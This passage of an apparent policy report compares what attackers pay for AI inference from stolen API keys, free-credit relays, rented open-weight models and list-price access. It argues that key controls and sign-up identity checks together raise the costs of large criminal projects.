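The substitutes limit how much controls on keys can raise an attacker's costs. The table compares them for one $80 intrusion attempt and for a project that uses $4,000 of inference at list price, or 500 hours at $8 an hour. It assumes an open-weight model would need the same number of hours.

| Source of inference | One $80 attempt | $4,000 of use | Who pays for the computing |
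|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential, bought and operated | $100 | $100 | The credential's owner |
| Relay that runs on free credit | $4–12 | $200–600 | The company that gave the credit |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | $10–80 | $500–4,000 | The attacker |
| List price | $80 | $4,000 | The attacker |

If stolen credentials disappeared, the cost of the single attempt wouldn't change, because a relay is already cheaper than a stolen credential for a job that small. The larger project would cost $100 to $500 more. Theft had saved that attacker $3,900, and switching to a relay would still save $3,400 to $3,800, or 87% to 97% as much. Relay prices would probably rise without stolen keys, which would lower these percentages.

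Large relays would have more trouble. To replace $1 million of stolen inference a month, an operator would need 10,000 new accounts with $100 of credit each. At 26 cents each, phone codes would cost only $2,600. But if each account also needed a $20 identity check, those would cost $200,000, while the credit would bring in $50,000 to $150,000. Controls on keys and checks at sign-up therefore work much better together. With both in place, a criminal with a large project would have to rent machines for $500 to $4,000 or pay list price.

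Key owners keep nearly all the benefit of blocking stolen keys even if criminals switch to free credit or rented machines, because those criminals no longer add to the owners' bills. A company that gives away credit loses only what the inference costs to supply. Potential victims of the attacks benefit much less, because a determined attacker without access to stolen keys or free credit could still rent a machine for ten hours for $80 or less.
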